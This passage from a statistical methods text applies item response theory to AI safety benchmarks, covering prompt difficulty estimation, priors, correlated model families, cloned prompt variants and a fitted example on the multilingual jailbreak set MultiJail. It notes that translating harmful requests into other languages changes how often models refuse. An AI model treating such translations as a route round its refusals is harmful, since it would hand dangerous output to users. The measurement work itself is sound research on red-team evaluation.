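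If every model refuses a prompt, the prompt's estimated difficulty falls without limit, because a lower difficulty always makes that result more probable. With 80 models at θ = 0 and a discrimination of 1, the probability that all 80 refuse is 0.58 at a difficulty of −5 and 0.996 at −10.

A prior keeps both estimates finite by penalizing extreme values, but for items like these it also determines what the estimates are. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 80 refusals give a difficulty of about −3.2. With a standard deviation of 3, they give −5.0.

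The same thing happens in real data. *OpenGameEval* (2026) describes a test of programming in a game engine in which 13 models tried each of 84 tasks 16 times, and no model solved six of the tasks. It reports difficulties of about 2.3 for those six under its main prior and about 11.8 under a looser one. The order of the 84 tasks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.999, so the choice of prior matters little to a tester who needs only the order. The discrimination estimates are more misleading. Under both priors, the six unsolved tasks ranked among the twelve with the highest discrimination, so a tester choosing the "most discriminating" tasks would have picked them, even though they provide no information about how the 13 models differ.

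### Half the models against the other half

Items that split the models almost perfectly cause a milder form of the same problem, and in a small pool some items will split them this way by luck. To measure the effect, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models at random into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each. On average over ten splits, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

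They then added a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the item's intercept, which is −ab. Retention rose to 68% and 76%. The priors shrink the inflated discrimination estimates at the top and leave most of the others unchanged. The AdvBench items with the highest estimates still lose about a third of their estimated discrimination when other models answer them.

Difficulty estimates are usually more stable than discrimination estimates. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translations of mathematics and general-knowledge questions and found that item difficulty was much more consistent across languages than item discrimination. Paquin and Jain calibrated MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with 14,042 questions, separately on two random groups of 500 models, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. Safety calibrations have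 all used far fewer models.

### One parameter or four

The 1PL is Rasch's formula, with one discrimination shared by all items. The 3PL adds a floor to the 2PL's curve, so that even the least cautious model has some chance of a safe response. The 4PL adds a ceiling as well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all four to each benchmark and compared them on two standard criteria, AIC and BIC. Both weigh twice the gain in log-likelihood against a penalty for each extra parameter. The penalty is 2 in AIC and the logarithm of the sample size in BIC, or about 5.1 for the roughly 170 models used here.

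The 2PL had a better AIC than the 1PL on all eight benchmarks, but the 1PL had a better BIC on seven. The reported differences imply that giving each item its own discrimination improved the fit by between 2.6 and 5.7 per item, depending on the benchmark. This exceeds the AIC penalty for the extra parameter on every benchmark, but exceeds the BIC penalty only on Health-ORSC, a benchmark of health questions.

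Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reject the equal-discrimination model that BIC favors. They argue that BIC favors it because of the size of the penalty, that equal discriminations contradict the roughly tenfold spread in the fitted values, and that their method of selecting items relies on that spread. The last argument only shows that unequal discriminations are convenient. The second is weaker than it looks, because noise alone would spread out the fitted values, and their own split-half test shows that the highest ones are mostly noise when there are no priors. Their best evidence is a likelihood-ratio test. If discriminations were equal, the test statistic would average about 1 per item, and the observed values are far too large for that.

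The discriminations differ, but 170 models are barely enough to identify which items have high ones. A 2PL with priors is a sensible compromise because it lets an item depart from the typical discrimination only as far as its data justify. The BIC result for the 2PL without priors doesn't count against this version. With 20 or 30 models, a tester who mainly wants difficulties would probably do better with the 1PL. Testing how well each formula predicts hidden responses would compare the two more directly, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses this approach to choose between models for another safety benchmark.

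Adding parameters to the formula rarely helped. The 3PL improved AIC only on HarmBench, where Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suspect that a lenient judge gives some items a floor. The 4PL was never the best model, and on several benchmarks it fitted worse than the 3PL. The optimiser must have failed there, because the 4PL includes the 3PL as a special case and would fit at least as well at its true optimum. Land and Bikel fitted a 4PL successfully, with 114 models, by fixing the θ values first and limiting every difficulty to between −2 and 2. They needed the ceiling to find mislabelled items, on which even the strongest models seem to fail. The dating-app question in a set of supposedly harmful prompts is one such item, so the method might be useful for screening safety prompts even if its difficulty estimates are not useful.

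### Five units of θ from 42 responses

Anthropic Red Team is a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts written by people. When Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated it, 67 of the 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts, yet the θ values of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The researchers present this spread as finer resolution among the safest models, and note that models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units of θ.

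A score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe responses in 1,000, and 0.999 means one. This difference is well beyond chance, but the distance of five units is much less certain.

First, these units are not standard deviations of the models tested. If the models followed the bell curve in the prior, about 12% of them would lie above 1.19, but at least 87% do. This is probably because the prior for difficulty is also centred on 0. The responses determine only the distance between models and prompts, and moving 77 models up reduces the prior probability less than moving 1,000 prompts down. If the responses imply an average distance of 3, the most probable arrangement under the priors puts the models at about 2.8 and the prompts at about −0.2.

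The prior on θ also has a large effect at the top of the range. Suppose for simplicity that every prompt has a discrimination of 1 and that the model at 6.06 gave one unsafe response. In the formula that Spagliardi and colleagues use, the prior pulls θ towards 0, and the estimate is the value of θ that equals the number of safe responses minus the number predicted. At 6.06 the curves must therefore predict about seven unsafe responses, although the model gave only one. The responses then contribute about 7 to the information and the prior contributes 1, which gives a standard error of 0.35. Without the prior, the curves would have to predict exactly one unsafe response, which would put the model near 8 with a standard error of about 1. The prior lowers the estimate by about two units and makes it look almost three times as precise. For a model with no unsafe responses, θ is finite only because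 of the prior.

The order of models with one, two or four unsafe responses depends on a few prompts, and it could change if a tester ran those prompts again. The tester can safely conclude from this calibration that a model with one unsafe response in 1,000 is more cautious on these prompts than a model with 43, but the raw scores already showed that.

### Short tests built from the fitted items

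Both teams also used their calibrations to shorten benchmarks. An adaptive test estimates θ from the model's responses so far, then picks the prompt that gives the most information at that estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated on three-quarters of the models and tested on the rest. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings. But with 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

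Spagliardi and colleagues got more varied results. On AIR-Bench 2024, six prompts out of 5,694 were enough for a rank correlation of 0.9 with the full scores. On HarmBench, random prompts did as well as adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection reached 0.9 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive method had not reached it with 3,000. Only 29 models had taken SafetyBench, and ten were set aside for testing, which left 19 to calibrate 11,435 items. An adaptive test tends to select the items with the highest estimated discrimination, and with so few models, those estimates are the most likely to be too high. The small sample can't be the whole explanation, because on the biology test WMDP the adaptive method did slightly better than random selection with equally few models.

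Even the good results are weaker evidence for stable difficulties than they may seem. A short test only has to reproduce the ranking from the full benchmark, and errors in individual items partly cancel out over 10 or 50 prompts. Someone comparing the difficulty of two variants of the same prompt can't rely on errors cancelling out.

### The standard error of one difficulty

Because difficulty enters the curve only through θ − b, a response carries as much information about b as about θ, namely a²P(1 − P). If the θ values and the discrimination are known, the standard error of a difficulty is

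SE(b) = 1 / √(number of models × average information per response)

If each model provides an average information of 0.2, 80 models give a total of 16 and a standard error of 0.25, while 20 models give a total of 4 and a standard error of 0.5. An average of 0.2 is optimistic for safety prompts, since a prompt with a discrimination of 1 that 95% of models refuse provides only about 0.05 per model.

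| Number of models | SE at average information 0.2 | SE at average information 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In practice, the tester also has to estimate θ and a, which adds to the error. In simulations with up to 1,000 test-takers, Takayama and Shimizu confirmed that the uncertainty about items shrinks with the square root of the number of test-takers, so halving it takes four times as many models.

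The difference in difficulty between a variant and its seed combines the errors of both estimates, so its standard error is about 0.35 with 80 models and 0.7 with 20. Translation into Chinese shifted difficulty by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 for two of the models in the previous section. A shift of that size in a single prompt would be barely detectable with 80 models and indistinguishable from noise with 20. Averages over hundreds of prompts are far more precise, so a tester can learn a perturbation's general effect long before learning the difficulty of any one variant.

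### Models have relatives

Exam boards calibrate questions on thousands of mostly unconnected people, whereas many of the 192 models used by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues share a developer or a base model. Four developers account for nearly half the pool (36 models from Alibaba, 19 from Mistral, 17 from OpenAI and 16 from Google). Some models from other developers are retrained versions of Meta's Llama, and two entries in the catalogue appear to be the same model under different names.

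In *OpenGameEval*, about four-fifths of the variation in ability was between the four providers rather than between models from the same provider. Assigning the models to providers at random reduced that share to about a quarter. This clustering alone wouldn't invalidate the standard errors, since the formula allows for models with similar θ. The standard errors become too small when related models respond alike to a particular prompt more often than their θ values predict. This seems to be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer or had the same architecture.

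Survey statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, to measure how much precision is lost when responses are correlated, where n is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies this to five models that classified software. Their classifications correlated at about 0.52, which made the five models equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Part of that correlation arises because some packages are easier to classify, so the correlation left after allowing for difficulty and θ, which is what matters for calibration, would be lower. If it is 0.2 and 80 models form 16 families of five, the design effect is 1.8, the 80 models are equivalent to about 44 independent ones, and the standard error rises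 from 0.25 to 0.34.

A random split into halves can't detect this, because it puts related models in both halves. The 1,000 leaderboard entries that Paquin and Jain used include only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of base family and size. They consider this redundancy harmless for item estimates. But the correlation of 0.992 only shows that another sample from the same 50 combinations would give the same difficulties, and models from a new developer might not. Putting each family entirely in one half would be a fairer test.

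Testers can reduce the problem when they choose the language models or when they fit the item response model. Land and Bikel chose 114 models so that no two models' answers correlated at 0.8 or more. *OpenGameEval* keeps related models but adds a term for the provider to the formula for θ. The term accounts for differences in overall ability between families, but not for a family's quirks on particular items.

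### Asking the same model again

A language model can answer the same prompt any number of times with varying responses, whereas a person remembers the question and so rarely gives a second independent answer. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. For 32% of the prompts, the verdict on the response changed at least once.

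It is tempting to make up for a shortage of models by sampling each one many times. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, give a formula that shows the limits of this. They split the variance of a benchmark score into a part that comes from randomness within each prompt, which more samples reduce, and a part that comes from differences between prompts, which they don't. The same algebra works for the share of models that refuse one prompt. With N models and k responses from each, the variance of the estimated share is

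(μ − μ² − σ²) / (Nk) + σ² / N

where μ is the average chance of refusal and σ² is the variance of that chance from model to model. Take a prompt with μ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.2, which means that most models nearly always refuse it or nearly always comply. One response from each of 80 models gives a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. Ten responses from each bring it down only to 5.1, at ten times the cost, whereas one response from each of 160 unrelated models would bring it down to 4.0.

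Repeated sampling is still worthwhile for prompts that many models sometimes refuse and sometimes answer. It also changes what the curve means. At temperature 0, a P of 70% mostly means that 70% of models with that θ refuse, and hardly describes any one model's behaviour. With several responses per model at ordinary settings, a tester can find out whether some models consistently refuse a prompt of middling difficulty while others consistently answer it, or whether each model's responses vary.

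## Statistical models for a family of cloned items

With 80 language models, a tester can estimate a prompt's difficulty with a standard error of about 0.25. Generating fresh prompts would be far more useful if each one didn't need a calibration like this before use. Psychometricians try to avoid this by calibrating the item family, meaning all the variants of one seed, and treating each new variant as another member. How well this works depends on how alike the variants are, and the available statistical models make different assumptions about that.

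### Five models for 200 prompts

Suppose a tester writes each of 20 seed requests in five forms, such as plain English, a translation and a hypothetical question, with two variants per form. This gives 200 prompts in 20 families of ten. If every prompt has a discrimination of 1, only the difficulties need to be estimated. The table lists the options for modelling them, from the strictest to the loosest.

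| Model | Difficulty b of a variant | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Identical clones | μ, the same for the whole family | 20 |
| Sum of feature effects | seed effect + form effect | 24 |
| Sum of feature effects with error | seed effect + form effect + ε, with ε ~ N(0, s²) | 25 |
| Family distribution | a random draw from N(μ, s²) | 21 |
| Separate difficulties | its own value, unrelated to its siblings | 200 |

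The identical-clones model needs the least data because it pools all the responses to a family. Ten variants, each answered by eight models, provide as much data as one prompt answered by 80. But if the variants differ, the results will not show it. Bejar and colleagues call this a major shortcoming of fitting one curve to all the questions from an item model.

Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model, published in 1973, builds each difficulty from the features of the item:

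b = q₁β₁ + q₂β₂ + … + q_Rβ_R

Here β is the effect of a feature and q records how often the feature occurs in the item. If a seed has a difficulty of 0.2, translation adds 0.5 and a hypothetical framing adds 0.3, then a translated hypothetical version has a difficulty of 1.0, even if no model has answered it. To estimate the effects, the tester has to vary the features independently. If all the translated prompts were about fraud and all the English ones about weapons, the tester couldn't separate the effect of translation from that of the topic.

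The model fails if it leaves out a feature that matters or if a feature's effect depends on the seed. The second would happen if translation made some of the harmful requests in the ten-language MultiJail set harder and others easier. Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden (2011) give an example of the model failing in *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation*. They reanalysed a test in which 1,350 children aged 6 to 14 completed analogies between geometric figures. The test had 11 difficulty levels with three items each, and they treated each level as a family. They asked whether the number of transformations and the number of elements in the figure could explain the family difficulties.

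Both features mattered, since each extra transformation or element raised the difficulty by about 0.9. But the first four families had the same number of each, so the two-feature model gave them all the same difficulty, −1.43. A model with a separate mean for each family estimated their difficulties at between −2.12 and −0.91. Geerlings and colleagues rejected the two-feature model. A tester who knew only that translation matters on average could make similar errors.

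An error term ε accounts for whatever the features leave out, including differences between two paraphrases of the same seed. The feature effects then predict the average difficulty of a kind of variant, and s, the standard deviation of the errors, measures how much individual variants differ from that average. When many features are missing, s becomes large, which shows that the predictions are imprecise.

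The family-distribution model treats the difficulties of a seed's variants as random draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, without using item features. Glas and van der Linden developed it in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning* (2003) for adaptive tests in which a program chooses a suitable family for each test-taker and then picks one of its items at random. Geerlings and colleagues combined it with Fischer's model by making each family's mean a sum of feature effects. They also let discrimination vary within families.

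Fitting the model means estimating the spread of each family together with its members. Geerlings and colleagues used a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that repeatedly draws plausible values for the test-takers' abilities, then the items, then the family means and spreads, using the latest values of the others for each draw. The estimate is the average of the draws over many thousands of rounds.

The statistical model also improves estimates for individual variants by pulling noisy ones towards the family mean. Suppose a family has mean μ = 0.4 and standard deviation s = 0.6, and the responses of 20 models put one variant at 1.4 with a standard error of 0.5. The variant's own data get a weight of s²/(s² + SE²) = 0.36/0.61, or 0.59. The combined estimate is 0.4 + 0.59 × 1.0, which is about 1.0, and its standard error falls to 0.38.

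The assumption of a normal distribution is probably the weak point for safety prompts. In the check by Moshood and colleagues, about one generated variant in ten had lost its harmful intent, and nearly every model answers such a prompt. If a family has nine sound variants whose difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.3, adding one broken variant 5 units above their average raises the standard deviation to 1.6. The statistical model would then greatly overestimate how much the sound variants differ and pull their estimates towards a mean that is too high. Reading the variants and removing the broken ones before the fit matters more here than the choice of algorithm.

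Giving every variant its own difficulty avoids all these assumptions, but it requires enough models to estimate each one. With 20 models, the standard error of 0.5 may exceed the real differences between variants in the same family, so the variant that looks hardest will often look that way by chance. Separate calibration also gives the tester no information about the next variant the program writes.

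The choice of model therefore determines which new prompts a tester can use. *Optimal test design with rule-based item generation* describes three ways to assemble a test. A program can choose from a pool of calibrated items, generate new items from calibrated families, or generate them directly from calibrated features. The last option would cover new combinations of features, but it relies on the feature effects being right.

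### The response curve of a whole family

If a tester knows a family's μ and s but not the difficulty of the particular variant, the chance of a safe response is an average over all the variants the program could have produced. Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson (2003), in *Calibrating Item Families and Summarizing the Results Using Family Expected Response Functions*, introduced this average as a summary of a family:

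F(θ) = ∫ 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) · φ(b; μ, s) db

where φ(b; μ, s) is the normal density of the difficulties. It differs from the curve of the average clone. Take a = 1, s = 1 and a model whose θ is two units above μ. The model responds safely to a clone of average difficulty 88.1% of the time. For a clone one unit easier the figure is 95.3%, and for a clone one unit harder it is 73.1%. The harder clone costs the model 15 percentage points, while the easier one gains it only 7, because the chance of a safe response is already close to its ceiling. Averaging over the whole distribution gives 84.5%.

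The same thing happens in reverse below μ. A model two units below it responds safely to the average clone 11.9% of the time and to a random clone 15.5% of the time. The family curve therefore lies closer to 50% at both ends and is flatter than the curve of any single clone. A good approximation is

F(θ) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−ka(θ − μ))), with k = 1 / √(1 + πa²s²/8)

For a = 1 and s = 1, k is about 0.85, so the family behaves like a single prompt with a discrimination of 0.85.

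This matters when a tester calibrates only the seed and assumes that its curve applies to the variants. Even if the seed has exactly the average difficulty, its curve is too steep for a random variant. A tester who observed safe responses to 84.5% of the variants would put the model 1.7 units above μ instead of 2. Very cautious and very lax models would both look less extreme than they are.

Bejar and colleagues corrected for this in their work on the GRE. They had parameters for one original question per item model, so they flattened that question's curve to allow for different assumed amounts of variation among the generated questions. In their simulations, the resulting scores were unbiased but somewhat less precise.

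A tester can also get the flatter curve directly from the data, by giving each language model its own random variant from every family and fitting one curve to the pooled responses. This probably helps to explain a simulation result in Lathrop and Cheng's *Item Cloning Variation and the Impact on the Parameters of Response Models* (2016). Ignoring differences in difficulty between clones biased the other item parameters in predictable ways but left the estimates for test-takers largely unaffected.

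Some safety judges give grades instead of a pass or fail. *Calibration of Polytomous Item Families Using Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (Johnson and Sinharay, 2003) extends the family curve to items with more than two possible scores, so a tester could fit the model to these grades without first choosing a cut-off between safe and unsafe.

### What it costs not to know the clone

Consider a Rasch test of 25 prompts, one random clone from each of 25 families, with s = 0.8 and every family mean equal to the θ of the model under test. Each clone differs from its family mean by an amount the tester doesn't know. That difference shifts the estimate of θ by about one twenty-fifth of its size, so the 25 independent differences together add a standard error of

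0.8 / √25 = 0.16

The randomness of the responses contributes about 0.43. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a total of about 0.46. A test of 22 prompts with known difficulties would be as precise, so the loss is equivalent to about three of the 25 prompts, which is small given that the clones never have to be calibrated.

The error is larger when comparing two models that each answer a separate set of 25 clones. The errors from the two sets combine, adding a standard error of 0.16 × √2, or 0.23, to the difference between the models' estimates. If two models of similar caution answer the same 25 clones, the unknown differences in the clones' difficulty shift both estimates by nearly the same amount and cancel out. With separate sets, drawing more clones reduces this part of the error as long as the tester has accurate estimates of the family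 means, but repeating the same prompts does not.

However, knowing a prompt's family can reveal little about that prompt's own difficulty. If s = 0.8, the family alone leaves a standard error of at least 0.8 for a variant's difficulty. Testing the variant on eight models, each supplying an average information of 0.2, would be just as precise. If s = 0.3, it would take about 56 such models, so family calibration is much more valuable when the variants are alike.

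Estimating the family mean requires a different allocation of responses from estimating the individual prompts. With J variants, n models answering each and an average information of I per response, the variance of the estimated mean is roughly

s²/J + 1/(JnI)

With s = 0.6, I = 0.2 and a budget of 80 responses, sending 4 variants to 20 models each gives a standard error of 0.39, while sending 20 variants to 4 models each gives 0.28. Using more variants shrinks the first term, while the total number of responses fixes the second.

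Geerlings and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations in which each test-taker answered one item per family. With 8 families and 500 test-takers, raising the number of clones from 10 to 20 halved the responses to each clone. The average error in the family means fell from 0.114 to 0.103, while the error for individual clones rose from 0.205 to 0.220. The gain in accuracy for the family means was small throughout, and it disappeared with 16 families and 1,000 test-takers.

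### How alike clones are in tests on people

The size of all these drawbacks depends on s. In the analogies test, Geerlings and colleagues estimated a within-family variance of 0.124, or a standard deviation of 0.35, on a scale where the children's abilities have a standard deviation of 1. On logistic curves with a typical discrimination of 1, the within-family standard deviation is roughly 0.5. The standard deviation of the family means was about three times that of the clones within a family, so family accounted for about 90% of the variance in difficulty. With only three items per family, the estimate of 0.35 is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 0.48. Some of the spread may come from the order of the items. Children made unexpectedly many mistakes on the first items of the easiest families, which Geerlings and colleagues attribute to warming up.

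Under the two-feature model, the within-family standard deviation rose to 0.53 because the error term included the variation that the features didn't explain. Therefore, s depends on how much the rest of the model explains, as well as on the clones.

The GRE questions of Bejar and colleagues were about as alike within each family. If family means have a standard deviation of τ and clones within a family have a standard deviation of s, the difficulties of two clones from the same family should correlate at τ²/(τ² + s²) across families. The correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 between test forms therefore imply that s is about 0.4 to 0.5 times τ. The true value is lower because sampling error also reduces the correlations.

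Bejar and colleagues also generated questions during an adaptive test, using item models they had made from 147 of the 408 questions in a released GRE pool. People's scores on this test correlated with their real GRE scores about as closely as scores from two sittings of the GRE correlate with each other. This was partly because experienced staff had generated sample questions from each item model by hand and excluded those whose questions seemed to differ too much in difficulty. They could do this because they knew what makes a mathematics question hard. Nobody has a comparable record of judging which rewording will make a language model refuse.

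Strong theory has also had some success with human test-takers. Peh and colleagues credit Susan Embretson with showing in 1998 that the design features of an item can predict its difficulty. Even so, *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation* reports that operational tests rarely use generated items, and even more rarely use items whose generation was guided by a cognitive theory.

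Language models can now write whole exams without a template. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 91 American college classes with 1,686 students. In 71 classes, students took a ten-question exam that OpenAI's o3-mini had written from the course materials. The other 20 classes, all in statistics, answered questions that human experts had written for a published Advanced Placement exam, which high-school students take for college credit. All students took the same pre-test, which put them on one scale.

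The machine-written questions were easier than the experts' questions, with an average difficulty of −0.45 versus 0.35, even though the program had kept only the ten it rated hardest out of 20 or more. They seem to have separated stronger students from weaker ones about as well, with an average discrimination of 1.3 versus 1.2. However, the researchers didn't assign the exams at random, and the two groups of classes mostly covered different subjects.

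Isley and colleagues in effect used a family-distribution model with all the questions in one large family. They needed it because an average class had fewer than 20 students, and most machine-written questions went to a single course. The Advanced Placement questions, by contrast, averaged about 200 respondents each. The model pulls estimates more strongly towards the common mean when data are sparse, which may partly explain why the machine-written questions had more uniform discriminations. A safety tester who compares a few heavily used benchmark prompts with many new variants would face the same artefact.

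The study doesn't measure how alike clones are, because it compares two sets of questions rather than items within families. *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't measure this either. Its generated questions measured most of the five personality facets satisfactorily, but this is little evidence of whether one question could replace another. A generator can produce a good set of items even if the difficulty of each new one is unpredictable.

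The human results are fairly encouraging for carefully designed templates, but there are reasons to expect a larger s for safety prompts. The GRE and analogies items changed in controlled ways, whereas a free paraphrase changes many features at once. Language models may also react to surface details that people ignore. Peh and colleagues, who design exams that let candidates use an AI assistant, recommend remeasuring the AI's own success rate on a question whenever the question's surface details change.

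### Items that only one test-taker ever sees

Some generators produce a new item for each test-taker, so no item collects enough responses to be calibrated. *Bayesian Analysis of Dynamic Item Response Models in Educational Testing* (Wang, Berger and Burdick, 2013) analyses a reading programme of this kind. A student chooses an article, and a computer replaces randomly selected words with blanks. For each blank, the student picks the missing word from four options. Another student who reads the same article gets different blanks and different wrong options.

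Wang and colleagues treat the items from one article as an ensemble. Each item's difficulty is

d = m + ε, with ε ~ N(0, 0.73²)

where m is the average difficulty of the article's items, which software calculates from the vocabulary and sentence structure of the text. This is the family-distribution model with both μ and s fixed in advance. The value of 0.73 comes from the design of the test, and Wang and colleagues didn't estimate it from responses. The data covered 1,983 students in Mississippi, of whom they analysed 25 in detail. They used the model to follow each student's reading ability over time, with separate terms for the day and the article.

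Earlier work on the programme found that success rates, averaged over many readings, agreed with the predictions. This supports the calculated means but is much weaker evidence for the spread, because a standard deviation of 0.73 flattens the response curve by only about 9% under the approximation above. When no two people answer the same item, the effect of a larger s on the responses is also almost indistinguishable from that of a lower discrimination.

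Anthropic's Bloom, which generates new test scenarios on every run, produces items much like these. An ensemble model could be applied to them, but the tester would need another source for the average difficulty, since harmful requests have no established measure comparable to an article's reading level. The tester would have to estimate the spread in difficulty from a separate calibration in which many models answer the same scenarios.

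### The safety data these models need

The 200 prompts described earlier, sent to 80 models, would meet the main requirements. Several seeds in every form let the tester estimate the average effect of translation and how much it varies between seeds. With a single seed, an effect of translation could be peculiar to that request.

Two variants per form help separate differences between seeds from differences between wordings. Zhou and colleagues used only one Chinese translation of each request, so if a model refused a request in English but answered it in Chinese, the cause might have been the language or that particular translation. A second, independent translation would help distinguish the two.

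The 200 prompts form 100 pairs of siblings that share both a seed and a form. Within these pairs, the variance of the estimated difficulties is the real variance s² plus the squared standard error of the estimates, so the tester has to subtract the squared standard error to estimate s. If the true s is 0.3 and 80 models give each prompt a standard error of 0.25, the estimate of s would typically fall between 0.26 and 0.33. With 20 models and a standard error of 0.5, it would typically fall between 0.20 and 0.37. Even with 20 models, then, the tester could estimate roughly how alike the variants are, but could hardly distinguish the difficulties of any two siblings.

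A small sample is riskier when the models are related. If models from the same developer share quirks on particular prompts and the design effect is 1.8, a tester who treats the models as independent subtracts too little error and counts the rest as differences between variants. On average, this would raise the estimate of s from 0.3 to about 0.54 with 20 models and 0.37 with 80.

Every model should also receive the same variants. People usually answer one item per family, but a tester can give a language model every variant, each in a fresh conversation. A model's responses to variants from the same family may still be more alike than θ explains, which testlet models address. Using the same variants also lets a tester see when a variant's difficulty differs between models, which none of the five formulas allows for. In Zhou and colleagues' data, translation into Chinese made requests harder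 for GPT-4o-mini and easier for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each model had received different translations, a tester couldn't have distinguished this reversal from a difference between the prompts.

Sending 200 prompts to 80 models produces 16,000 responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected about a million to calibrate existing benchmarks, so a design with proper families would add relatively few.

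## A fitted example: safety prompts translated into ten languages

A study published in May 2026 tested whether a seed's difficulty plus a fixed effect of translation is enough to predict the difficulty of the translated prompt. The researchers fitted an item response model to 1.9 million responses to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages.

### 315 requests, 61 configurations

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, assembled MultiJail from 315 English prompts, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful output. Native speakers translated every prompt into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Each request therefore has a family of ten prompts, with only one per language, so the effects of language can't be separated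 from those of wording.

In the 2026 study, researchers sent all 3,150 prompts to 61 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. A configuration is a model at particular randomness settings, and the 61 come from only 16 models. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times. GPT-5.2 judged the responses. Two people checked 300 of them and agreed with its safe-or-unsafe verdict 93% and 97% of the time.

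### The terms of the model

The formula is a 2PL with extra terms for language:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ + δ − b − γ − τ)))

| Term | Meaning | How many |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The configuration's safety trait, as measured in English | 61 |
| δ | The configuration's shift in a given language | 61 × 9 |
| b | The prompt's difficulty in English | 315 |
| γ | The language's overall effect on difficulty | 9 |
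| τ | The remainder for one prompt in one language | 315 × 9 |

Each prompt also has a discrimination a, which is the same in every language. English is the reference, so δ, γ and τ are zero for English.

For a prompt with a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, a configuration at θ = 1.3 responds safely in English about 94% of the time. Suppose the configuration's trait is 0.3 lower in Thai, and Thai prompts are 0.2 easier overall. These changes nearly cancel, so the predicted rate in Thai is 93%. If this prompt also has a remainder of 1 in Thai, the rate falls to 74%.

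Here τ plays the same role as the error term ε in the family models. Those models have no equivalent of the shift δ, which lets translation into Chinese make prompts harder for one model and easier for another. But δ moves all prompts in a language together, so the formula can't represent a model that fails on one particular Thai prompt while other models handle it.

### Why the model needs anchors

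The responses alone can't determine these terms. If we raise the remainder of every Thai prompt by 0.5 and lower the overall effect of Thai by 0.5, every predicted probability stays the same.

*Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example with five items and two groups. For people at the same trait level, the log-odds of a positive response to the five items are higher in the second group by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the fifth item hasn't shifted will estimate the shifts as −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and will overestimate the second group's average trait by 0.8. Both versions predict the same responses, but in the analyst's version the three items that didn't shift appear to have shifted the most.

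The MultiJail researchers therefore needed anchor prompts, with remainders close to zero in all nine translations. A standard method, which repeatedly discards items that behave differently between groups, discarded every candidate. Loosening the method produced anchors that covered only a narrow range of difficulty. With these anchors, the languages' overall effects and their average remainders had a correlation of 0.94 in absolute value, so the model could hardly separate the two terms.

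The researchers instead ranked prompts by how much their fitted curves differed between languages and chose 40 with small differences. For the other 275 prompts, they used a horseshoe prior, which pulls small remainders strongly towards zero but leaves large ones almost untouched.

These anchors are better than the other prompts but far from perfect. In a separate test based on raw scores, the steepness of an anchor differed from English in 3 of the nine other languages on average, compared with 5.6 for the other prompts. The researchers also tried their method on simulated data in which half the prompts had real shifts. When the shifts went equally in both directions, only 4% of the chosen anchors were shifted prompts. When all the shifts made prompts harder, 60% were, which is worse than choosing at random.

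Preferring small remainders also rests on an assumption. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) analyses a related rule that picks the version with the smallest total shift. If discriminations are equal, the rule is certain to recover the true shifts when more than half of the items haven't shifted at all. MultiJail may not have that many unshifted items, since the median remainder was 0.46 in size even with the horseshoe prior.

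Bad anchors would have little effect on the comparison between prompts. They move all the remainders in a language by the same amount, so the differences between prompts in that language don't change. They also move the estimate of the language's overall effect by that amount in the opposite direction. That estimate would be wrong, but each prompt's total shift in difficulty would stay the same.

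The split between δ and γ is even less certain. Raising every configuration's trait in Thai by 0.3 and making every Thai prompt 0.3 harder leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, and anchors can't separate the two terms because both apply to all prompts. Only the priors, or some other constraint, determine whether the model fit shows less cautious models in Thai or harder Thai prompts. That choice affects statements about a whole language, such as the finding that 44% of the non-anchor prompts are harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 17% to 27% in seven of the other languages.

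### What the remainder adds

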